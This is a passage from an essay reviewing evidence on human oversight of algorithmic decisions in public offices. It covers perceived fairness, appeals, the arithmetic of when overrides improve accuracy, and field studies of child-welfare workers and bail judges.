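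Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, integrity and benevolence (goodwill towards the people affected) higher when a civil servant decided. The benevolence rating was still negative with a civil servant, at −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.68 for the fully automated version. The researchers suggest that people dealing with a city can't switch to another provider, as bank customers can, and that some participants may have considered even a warning too harsh.

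The version with a civil servant also scored about 1.25 points higher for overall fairness. The ratings for ability and integrity could statistically account for this difference. This fits the idea that people consider the process fairer because they think a civil servant makes it more competent and principled. But everyone gave these ratings in one sitting, so a general dislike of full automation could also have lowered all of them.

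Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, compared more levels of human involvement. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through MTurk. Each participant read about one level of involvement in three public decisions: where to send police, which students a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. Participants rated the fairness of each procedure from 1 to 7, without learning the outcome of any particular case.

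| Procedure | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A person always does their own analysis as well as using the algorithm's | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A person usually relies on the algorithm alone, and only sometimes does their own analysis | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm decides, and nobody can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Participants rated decisions with high human involvement as the fairest and fully automated decisions as the least fair. The differences were small, and even full automation scored above the midpoint of the scale. Combining an algorithm with high human involvement seemed fairer than a person deciding alone, partly because participants expected it to be more accurate. Expected accuracy did not explain why full automation scored lowest, so participants seem to have had another objection to it.

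The third row gives a reason to doubt perceived fairness as a test of human review. Participants read that the person usually just followed the algorithm, which is close to what regulators call a rubber stamp. They still rated this procedure about as fair as one in which a person did all the work.

### Why the results differ

The two experiments that found benefits from human involvement conflict with the loan study less than they seem to. The table compares each form of involvement with full automation. All the ratings used seven-point scales, but the loan study averaged the answers to seven questions about the procedure, while the others used one question about fairness.

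| Study | What the person does | Difference in fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Yurrita and colleagues, loans | Checks cases in which the system has low confidence | Almost none |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, low involvement | Sometimes does their own analysis | 0.20 points |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, high involvement | Always does their own analysis | 0.56 points |
| Yurrita and colleagues, rentals | Evaluates the output and decides whether to send the warning | 1.25 points |

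The first two rows describe similar roles, in which a person looks closely at only some cases. The difference of 0.20 points is about an eighth of a standard deviation, well within the loan study's margin of error. By a rough calculation, the loan data are more likely if there is no effect than if there is an effect of that size, but by a factor of less than two. They fit less well with an effect as large as that of high involvement.

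The wording of the descriptions may therefore explain much of the disagreement, and Yurrita and colleagues suggest something similar. In the loan study, a person supervised the machine's decisions, while in the rental study, the machine advised a person who decided. Participants in the rental study also saw a diagram and a worked example, which may have made the civil servant's role more vivid. But wording does not explain everything, because in an experiment by Wang and colleagues, a person supervised every decision and perceived fairness still did not clearly improve. Perhaps people pay more attention to who makes the final decision than to how many cases a person sees.

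Another difference is that participants in the loan study knew that Kim had lost, while Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants judged a general policy without knowing who would win or lose. People tend to think a procedure is fairer when it favours them, so the researchers had good reason not to give participants a personal stake. But this also means that none of the participants had lost anything. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach got much the same answers when they asked whether people would want a procedure for a decision about themselves and for a decision about the public. This is some reassurance, but participants were still only imagining a refusal, which is quite different from receiving one.

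The effect of oversight might also depend on the stakes. In the loan study, half the participants read that Kim wanted to buy a house and half that Kim wanted a holiday. They agreed that the house mattered more, but the researchers found no evidence that oversight had a different effect in the two cases. Such a difference is harder to detect than an overall effect, and the margin of error here is about half a standard deviation. Comparisons across studies are even less conclusive, because the type of organisation, the human's role and the questions also differed. Researchers could learn more by keeping one scenario and changing only what the human does.

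### Reasons can matter more than a human signature

An office that can't put a person on every case might still make its decisions seem fairer by explaining them better. Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested this in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* with 4,250 people who matched the German population in age, gender and education. Participants read official decisions about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and admission to a master's course. Each decision had either an official's signature or a notice that it was fully automated.

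The researchers also varied the reasons given for the decision. In the daycare example, the office told a mother that it couldn't offer her child a place. Some versions gave no reason, and some referred only to the "applicable regulations". Others described the general rule for allocating places. The most specific versions also explained either that her chosen daycare centres were full, or that she could have got an offer if she had considered centres further away.

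The table shows how each version's fairness rating, on a seven-point scale, differed from that of a human decision without reasons. The figures come from the paper's statistical model, which combines the three scenarios and adjusts for participants' backgrounds.

| Reason given | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| Reference to the regulations | +0.40 | −0.28 |
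| General rule | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 |
| What caused the result | +0.82 | +0.64 |

Giving specific reasons reduced the gap in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions from 0.58 points to about 0.2. It also made an automated decision seem fairer than a human decision with no reasons. This suggests that a benefits office could improve perceived fairness more by clearly stating why it refused an application than by adding an official's signature. The finding also fits what potential decision subjects asked for in the interviews about holiday rentals.

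The human involvement in this experiment was only a signature, so the results don't show that giving reasons is better than a careful human review. The decisions also had simple causes that the office could explain in one sentence. A decision from a model that combines dozens of details may have no equally simple reason. The researchers note that giving reasons might work differently for more complicated or disputed decisions.

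Participants also couldn't check whether the reasons were true, so a false statement that the daycare centres were full would presumably have satisfied them just as well. A specific reason is valuable to the mother mainly if it is true or if she can find out that it isn't.

### Letting people choose how much the machine does

None of these experiments let decision subjects set the level of automation. Lee and colleagues came closest, because their participants changed the algorithm's result, but those participants did not choose whether the algorithm or a person should decide. In the other studies, participants read about arrangements that somebody else had chosen. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about a right to opt out of automation.

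A direct test could copy the paired design that Bailey and colleagues used to study operators. Some applicants would choose between an automated decision and a human one, and each would have a partner who got the same kind of decision without choosing it. If those who chose rated the procedure as fairer, the choice itself would be valuable to them, apart from any advantage of having a human decide. If the ratings were the same, an office could concentrate on finding the best procedure for each kind of case.

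Having a choice could also make a procedure seem less fair. An applicant who chose an automated decision and was rejected might blame himself, or suspect that the office would use his choice to dismiss his complaint. To test this, researchers would have to ask people both after they choose and after they get their results.

### Can an appeal make an unfair system seem fair?

One objection to using perceived fairness as a goal is that, as noted earlier, an appeal could win acceptance while changing almost nothing. Suppose again that 100 of the benefits office's 1,000 refusals are wrong, and that the office adds an appeal but tells reviewers to confirm every refusal. Applicants may rate the new procedure as fairer, but the 100 people wrongly refused still don't get their benefits.

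The experiments give this objection considerable support. In the loan study, ratings rose when people read that Kim could appeal, although no appeal took place. The description would have had the same effect if the bank had privately planned to reject every appeal. Henning and Langenbach's reference to the regulations also made decisions seem fairer overall, although it gave no information about the case. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, a person who usually followed the algorithm seemed about as fair as one who did all the work without it.

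An appeal that deceives people could also help a bad system last longer, because those who believe they had a fair chance may be less likely to complain to a newspaper or campaign for a better model. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite research that links perceived fairness to compliance with the law, which gives authorities a reason to treat people fairly but also a motive to appear fair.

However, people don't seem to be completely fooled. Participants in the loan study mostly denied that Kim had a voice or influence, even with an appeal. A hearing can also have value for a person whose refusal stands, because it's better to lose after someone has listened than to lose unheard. But this defence applies only to honest hearings. If a reviewer has orders to confirm every refusal, her attention isn't a sign of respect, and an applicant who learned of the orders would probably be angrier than if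 there had been no appeal.

Defenders of appeals can reply that an appeal process that changes results makes the system actually fairer. If an independent reviewer corrects 20 of the 100 wrong refusals, those 20 people get the money they were owed, so any increase in perceived fairness is at least partly deserved. This is a good reply, and it explains why the reviewer's authority to change decisions matters much more than the wording of the letter.

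Appeals can change results without reducing the number of mistakes. Suppose an office has made 100 mistakes and 40 people appeal, of whom 20 were wrongly refused and 20 rightly refused. If the reviewer reverses the 20 wrong refusals, 80 mistakes remain. If she gives in to whoever argues best and reverses ten of each, she corrects ten mistakes and makes ten new ones, so the office still has 100 mistakes and confident speakers now have an advantage. The reversal rate is the same in both cases, and applicants might give the same fairness ratings.

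### What a study would have to measure

To separate real from apparent fairness, researchers need to vary whether an appeal exists and whether it can correct mistakes. Suppose they randomly assign 1,000 refused people to each of three procedures, and 100 in each group were wrongly refused. If the objection is right, the results might look like this.

| Procedure | Fairness rating when the letter arrives | Wrong decisions after any appeals |
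|---|---|---|
| No appeal | Low | 100 |
| Appeal that always confirms the refusal | Higher | 100 |
| Appeal to a reviewer who corrects mistakes | Higher | 80 |

The study has to measure both ratings and the number of wrong decisions, because ratings alone would not distinguish the last two procedures and the number of wrong decisions alone would not distinguish the first two. It needs the right answer for every participant, including those who never appeal, to count the mistakes that remain. It should also compare those mistakes across groups, because some groups appeal less than others.

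The researchers should ask for ratings again after the appeals and report winners' and losers' ratings separately. Otherwise the third procedure might score better just because 20 people won. If losers also rate it higher than the appeal that always confirms the original decision, they have probably noticed something better about the procedure itself.

Finally, the researchers should tell participants how many wrong refusals each kind of appeal corrected and ask for their ratings again. If ratings for the useless appeal fall sharply, people had approved of it because they lacked information, and publishing an independent check of appeal results would help. If the ratings stay high, people value the chance to speak even when they know it achieves nothing, and high ratings would be poor evidence that a system treats people correctly.

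Nobody should run this experiment with real benefits, because researchers would be knowingly giving some people a useless appeal. In a laboratory, they could offer participants small bonuses for work with clear right answers, let a deliberately imperfect program decide who had earned one, and pay everyone what they were owed at the end. In real offices, they could compare existing appeal procedures by surveying applicants and having independent experts recheck a random sample of decisions.

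## Whether overrides make decisions more accurate

Overriding a machine's result corrects a mistake if the result was wrong and creates one if it was right. Overrides therefore make an office's decisions more accurate only if its caseworkers can tell wrong results from right ones fairly well.

For a yes-or-no decision, it is possible to calculate how well. Let *e* be the share of the machine's results that are wrong, *d* the share of those wrong results that people override, and *f* the share of right results that they override. People then correct *ed* of all results and spoil (1 − *e*)*f*, so accuracy changes by

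*ed* − (1 − *e*)*f*.

Overrides make decisions more accurate when *d* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*, where *e* is the machine's error rate, *d* is the share of its wrong results that people override, and *f* is the share of its right results that they override. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, *d* must be more than nine times *f*, because there are nine times as many right results as wrong ones.

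Suppose an algorithm is right 90% of the time, and a caseworker overrides half of its wrong results. If she also overrides 5% of the right ones, accuracy rises by 0.5 percentage points. If she overrides 10% of the right ones, accuracy falls by 4 points. The office would then make fewer mistakes without her overrides, even though she sounds like a competent reviewer.

The condition amounts to more than half of all overrides being right. An office can check this version more easily because it can investigate a sample of overrides without finding the right answer in every case.

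The condition is harder to meet when the machine is more accurate. For the model in the earlier example of review thresholds, the table shows what happens if the caseworker overrides 50% of wrong results and 10% of right ones in every group.

| Applications | Wrong results | Wrong results corrected | Right results reversed | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 easy | 12 | 6 | 59 | 53 more |
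| 300 middling | 30 | 15 | 27 | 12 more |
| 100 hard | 30 | 15 | 7 | 8 fewer |

Errors rise from 72 to 129 if the reviewer can override any decision, but fall to 64 if she sees only the 100 hard applications. With the same skill, she can therefore increase or reduce errors depending on which cases the office sends her.

The calculation also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. With the earlier costs of £1,000 for a wrongful refusal and £200 for a wrongful payment, overriding refusals reduces the total cost if more than one in six of those overrides is right, while for approvals the threshold is five in six. An office with these costs might reasonably let caseworkers reverse refusals quite freely, even if this lowered accuracy.

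### An experiment in which adjustments lowered accuracy

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people improve a machine's estimates when allowed to change them. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, estimated how 20 American high school students had done in a maths test. The task and the nine pieces of information about each student were the same as those used by Dietvorst and colleagues.

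Before each block of five students, participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers selected the estimates so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles for any student. One group of 108 people had to submit the estimates unchanged. The other 184 could change them as much as they liked, and 40% of the time they received estimates from the source they had not chosen. During the experiment, nobody learned how accurate their predictions were.

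People chose the model in 66% of cases when they could not change its estimates, and a statistically significant 7 percentage points more often when they could. Since the two sources were equally good, this is evidence that at least these fairly technical students preferred the algorithm to another person.

Those who could make changes did so for 63% of the estimates, and their predictions were slightly worse.

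| Comparison | Result | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, unchangeable and changeable estimates | 17.4 and 18.0 percentiles | Yes (*p* = 0.04) |
| Average error when people could change estimates, from the model and from a person | 18.3 and 17.7 percentiles | No |
| Share of estimates changed, large and small errors | 60% and 64% | Yes (*p* = 0.02) |
| Average size of a change, large and small errors | 9.6 and 11.3 percentiles | Yes (*p* < 0.001) |

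The increase in error was 0.6 percentiles, or about 3%, and its *p*-value was close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that adjustments increased error, but no evidence that they increased it by much. It doesn't show that people were worse at correcting the model than at correcting another person.

Most worryingly, people intervened less when the estimate was further from the truth. Sele and Chugunova conclude that participants failed to serve as an "emergency brake". However, participants had no information that the model lacked. If a student did far better than her profile suggested, nothing on the screen would have shown it. A caseworker who saw only the form that the model had used would have roughly the same problem, but one who can telephone the applicant has a much better chance of noticing a large error.

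Participants who could make changes also rated their confidence in their predictions higher, at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who could not. An office therefore shouldn't treat its caseworkers' confidence as evidence that their overrides make decisions more accurate.

### Why this does not contradict the earlier experiments

In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues and by Bohlen and colleagues, people who could adjust a model generally made smaller errors, mainly because fewer of them rejected it and relied on their own, worse judgement.

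In Sele and Chugunova's study, participants who rejected the model got an equally accurate estimate from another person, so greater use of the model could not improve the predictions. The only remaining effect came from participants' adjustments, which made the predictions slightly less accurate.

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts can make the forecasts less accurate but also make people more likely to accept the model. Suppose a model is off by 18 percentiles on average, people's adjustments increase this to 18.6, and people who make their own forecasts are off by 24. Suppose also that 50% of people accept the model if they can't change it, and 70% if they can.

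| Arrangement | Average error if everyone must use the model | Average error if people may reject it |
|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 18.0 | 21.0 |
| Changes allowed | 18.6 | 20.2 |

Allowing changes makes forecasts less accurate in the first column and more accurate in the second, even though the adjustments are equally bad in both. The last study by Dietvorst and colleagues fits this explanation, because in the round when participants could not choose their method, the unchanged model was more accurate than forecasts that participants could adjust freely.

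An office can usually require its staff to start from the model's recommendation, so the first column is closer to its situation. To justify allowing overrides, it therefore needs evidence that they make decisions more accurate. Experiments in which people used the model more when given some control aren't enough.

### Does it help to judge the case first?

One explanation for poor overrides is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. A caseworker who sees a recommended refusal may read the whole file with refusal in mind. Requiring her to decide before she sees the recommendation might prevent this.

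In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with imaginary criminal cases. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw an assessment of each case, supposedly from an AI system, which matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

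Half the participants saw the assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The others gave their own judgement first, then saw the assessment and confirmed or changed it. The table shows how many participants gave the answer that the witness statements supported when the AI was wrong.

| Step | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, with the AI's assessment off the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
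| Confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who judged first were more accurate before they saw the wrong assessment, and this difference, shown in the first row, was statistically significant. But many of them abandoned their initial judgment after seeing the assessment, and their accuracy fell from 66% to 43%. This was not significantly better than the 34% for those who saw the AI first.

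Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's wrong assessment, while 67 chose "medium", which was neither the AI's answer nor the one the witnesses supported. The mistaken advice seems to have made people unsure more often than it fully persuaded them. A caseworker who has to approve or refuse an application can't choose "medium", so it is hard to predict what these participants would have done in that position.

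A second experiment, in which 260 people each judged nine cases, had a similar result. In the three cases where the AI was wrong, judging first again improved people's own judgements. But after seeing the AI's assessment, only 31.3% of those who judged first got all three right, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the assessment first.

These experiments used members of the public and fairly obvious cases, so they provide little evidence about experienced staff. Agudo and colleagues cite two experiments with more encouraging results. In one, by Green and Chen, people predicted more accurately if they made their own estimate before seeing an algorithm's. In the other, by Buçinca and colleagues, judging first reduced agreement with wrong advice about food. Judging first may therefore help in some tasks, but an office would need to measure the final decisions, because better first opinions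 don't guarantee better results.

### Child-welfare workers who received faulty scores

Professionals with other sources of information may do better. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether the county should investigate each report of possible neglect or abuse.

In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child being placed outside the home was high enough, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, which a worker could decline only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that a technical fault had miscalculated some of the tool's inputs. This let the researchers compare the score workers saw with the one they should have seen, without deliberately showing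 workers wrong scores.

Workers did not follow the scores blindly. They investigated almost 60% of cases whose score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, compared with around 30% of other cases in that range. They were less successful at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where they investigated 66% of all cases shown as mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

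Some later evidence suggests that the workers were noticing real risk. More than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores between 11 and 15 led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the workers' success partly to the information they still had. They could hear the caller and find the correct details in the county's records even when the tool used the wrong ones. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who had always worked with a score might not do as well.

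The study does not establish that overrides made decisions more accurate overall. Workers overrode 34% of all "mandatory" labels and 43% of the mistaken ones. Mistaken labels could account for most of these overrides only if about 40% or more of the "mandatory" labels were wrong, which is unlikely because most displayed scores were equal or very close to the correct ones. So most of these overrides probably went against labels that the tool would have produced even without the fault.

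Overriding a correctly calculated score is not necessarily a mistake, because the score is only a prediction and a worker may have learned from the call that a child was safe. But nobody knows what would have happened to most of the families the county did not investigate. The study is therefore good evidence that experienced workers can detect some errors, but much weaker evidence about whether the county would have done better by following the tool.

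### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Bail decisions have the same problem of missing outcomes. If a judge detains someone before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed a court date or committed another offence. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city.

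The judges received risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. They overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, including about 12% of those to release and over half of those to detain. The law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial (a missed court appearance or a new arrest), so the researchers had a fairly clear standard for judging the decisions.

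The study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the study compared her decisions with releasing the 80% whom the algorithm rated least risky. Matching the rates matters because a judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if she is very good at predicting it.

The researchers still had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges roughly at random, so lenient judges released people whom stricter judges would have detained. The researchers used the resulting differences in misconduct to make this estimate. Without this method, they could have concluded only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

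At the judges' own release rates, overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) report the same 90–10 split in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

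The better and weaker judges used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way, but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

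This weakens the common argument that people should have an override because they have information the model lacks. The weaker judges also had such information, and using it made their decisions worse. Extra information helps only if the person can tell which facts predict the outcome.

However, the judges had unusually little opportunity to learn more about each case. They generally decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant or the lawyers, and the hearings usually lasted less than five minutes. A caseworker with half an hour to make phone calls might find much better reasons to override. The result is most relevant to offices where reviewers decide quickly from a summary.

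Other field studies have also had mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite one in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations hired worse employees, and another in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they knew more.

### Are people and machines better together?

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 laboratory experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in which people worked with AI. Their main finding was that the combinations did significantly worse on average than the better of the human or the AI working alone.

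This comparison is demanding because the combination must beat whichever of the two is more accurate alone. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time, caseworkers alone are right 80% of the time, and the two together are right 87% of the time. The combination is less accurate than the machine alone, but an office that decides everything by hand would still gain seven percentage points by giving its caseworkers the machine. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence against assuming that adding a person to a good system will improve it, but not against giving people a system to help them.

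Results also varied around the average. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the combinations often fell short on decision tasks and showed more promise on creative ones. They were also more likely to succeed when people alone outperformed the AI. This fits the override condition, because a less accurate AI leaves people more mistakes to correct and fewer right answers to change wrongly. The findings could therefore become less favourable to overrides as models improve, unless people get better at recognising the remaining mistakes.

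A more recent test suggests that the timing of human involvement matters as well as the amount. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) developed *AutoResearchClaw*, a 23-stage system of AI agents that takes a research idea, runs experiments and writes a paper. They ran it on ten machine-learning topics with seven levels of human involvement. Each completed paper received a quality score from 1 to 10, with 5 or above counting as acceptance.

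| Mode | When the system received human input | Completed papers (of 10) | Average score | Accepted papers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Never | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Three fixed checks | Literature, experiment design and final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Before experiments | Literature, hypotheses and experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| After experiments | Analysis, draft and final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
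| Six important decisions | All the points in the two rows above | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Ends of phases | Eight stages | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Every step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

The researchers report an acceptance rate of 87.5% for the mode with six important decisions, counting only completed papers. This mode was still the best when all ten topics were counted. They argue that approving every step adds noise, while well-chosen interventions address the decisions that matter most.

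This calls for caution because the system's developers ran the test and no people took part. The "human" input was a script the developers wrote, so the test shows what useful guidance might achieve at different stages, not whether real reviewers would provide it. It provides almost no evidence about *d* or *f* in the override condition.

It also isn't obvious why human input at every step should score two points lower than input at six decisions. Both modes received the same scripted guidance at the six important points, and most of the additional input in the every-step mode was simple approval. Chance may explain part of the difference, since each result covers at most ten papers and the system's output varies a lot between runs. In a separate test on the same topics, taking the best of three fully automated runs gave an average of 5.62, compared with 4.03 here.

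Another problem is that, for the one topic Liu and colleagues describe in detail, the score came from the system's own final quality check, a stage at which the best mode received guidance. The paper's intervention counts also conflict. Its table lists six for the best mode and 23 for approving every step, while its text gives 19 and 29. Concentrating review on a few important decisions is sensible, but the arithmetic of easy and hard cases supports it better than this test does.

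### Can a duty to review protect a flawed system?

If people often override badly, laws that require human oversight may do harm beyond wasting reviewers' time. Ben Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies then legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person with the final say. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show that any proposed human oversight works before they rely on it.

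Suppose the benefits office buys a model that wrongly refuses 20% of eligible applicants with irregular incomes. Without human review, the office would probably have to fix or abandon the model. If a caseworker approves each refusal, management can say that the model only gives advice. If she corrects one in ten of the mistakes, 18% of these applicants are still wrongly refused, but the model is easier to defend. Management may also blame her when someone discovers the problem. Agudo and colleagues similarly complain that people credit the algorithm when a system succeeds and blame the human when it fails.

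People sometimes correct an algorithm's mistakes because they have information that the model lacks. The hotline workers in Allegheny County noticed many faulty scores, and one in ten of the bail judges beat the algorithm. A country that banned overrides would lose these corrections. These cases show that oversight can work, but they don't justify assuming that it will. An office would still have to find out whether its own caseworkers beat the algorithm, since nine in ten of the judges did not.

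Another reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy. An applicant may want somebody who can explain the refusal, take responsibility for it and put it right. These are real benefits even if the reviewer makes as many mistakes as she corrects. But a reviewer who signs a decision she couldn't check provides very little accountability.

Evidence from the courts suggests that accountability doesn't necessarily make people use algorithms better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examined bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges seem to have been protecting themselves from criticism more than making better predictions.

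A recommendation can protect a decision-maker from blame even if it adds no information. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges are less exposed to blame when they follow a recommendation. McKay (2025) likewise reports in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. If caseworkers respond in this way, the algorithm may strongly influence decisions that are formally theirs, with little blame falling on either.

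Green's argument seems right about where the burden of proof should lie, but it doesn't settle what to do when oversight fails. The office should stop using a bad algorithm, but if the algorithm is good and the overrides are bad, as they were for most of the bail judges, limiting overrides might help the people affected more than abandoning the algorithm. The office can only tell these situations apart by measuring both how often the algorithm is wrong and how often people correct it.

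### Ways to improve overrides

Overrides make decisions less accurate when caseworkers reverse more right results than wrong ones. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong, and caseworkers override 50 of the wrong results and 90 of the right ones, errors rise from 100 to 140.

The office could limit how many results caseworkers may override. If it allowed 50 overrides and the share of good ones stayed the same, those overrides would correct about 18 mistakes and create 32, leaving 114 errors. That is fewer errors than with unlimited overrides but more than with none. A limit is useful mainly if it makes caseworkers choose their best overrides. As noted earlier, limits on the size of an adjustment can also prevent useful corrections.

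Requiring a second person to approve each override could do better. If that person approved 80% of the good overrides and 30% of the bad ones, 40 corrections and 27 new mistakes would remain, so errors would fall to 87. Allegheny County required something similar for its mandatory cases. But the requirement makes disagreeing with the machine more work than agreeing, so a busy caseworker may stop proposing overrides. To avoid encouraging her to accept results automatically, the office would also need to check some of the results she did not override.

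Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and another person or a committee resolve any differences. This takes more work but can make better use of disagreement. Suppose caseworkers alone get 8% of cases wrong, the model gets 10% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 applications, they would disagree on 164 and both be wrong on eight. If the person or committee resolving the disagreements got 80% of them right, about 41 errors would remain.

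That result would be impressive, but it assumes that the caseworker's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. This is optimistic, because missing records often make the same cases difficult for both. The caseworker would also have to examine all 1,000 applications properly. This arrangement suits decisions that could lead to someone losing their home better than it suits routine renewals.

People may not know they are bad at overriding, and feedback on past overrides would address this problem, which the other remedies do not. The participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment received no feedback, and a caseworker may get very little. The office may never find out whether an applicant she approved was eligible if the model would have refused him, and it will usually learn that she was wrong to confirm a refusal only if the applicant appeals.

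The office could investigate a random sample of her overrides and show her the results, including which reasons proved reliable. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant facts the algorithm omits, such as a defendant's financial resources when setting bail. This is plausible, but they did not test whether such training works.

Feedback also requires more data than an office might expect. If 60 of a caseworker's 100 investigated overrides were right, her true rate could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, which is barely enough to conclude that her overrides help. A manager who judged her on five or ten cases would mostly be rewarding luck, so it may be better to start with feedback about the whole team and particular types of case.

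With enough data, the office could give reviewers with good records more freedom to override. In the bail study, experience and demographics did not distinguish the best judges from the rest, although the best judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The office should therefore assess reviewers by their checked decisions rather than their seniority or confidence. It would also have to keep checking, since someone who was good at correcting last year's model might be worse at correcting its replacement.

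Software could use past overrides to adjust its level of automation. Liu and colleagues' system has a feature, SmartPause, that pauses more often at stages where the researcher has frequently overridden it and less often where she has usually approved its work. In a benefits office, this could give a caseworker who made many bad overrides more opportunities to make them, while one who approved everything without reading it could gradually stop seeing cases. The software should instead respond to how often a caseworker's overrides were right, which is possible only if somebody investigates them.
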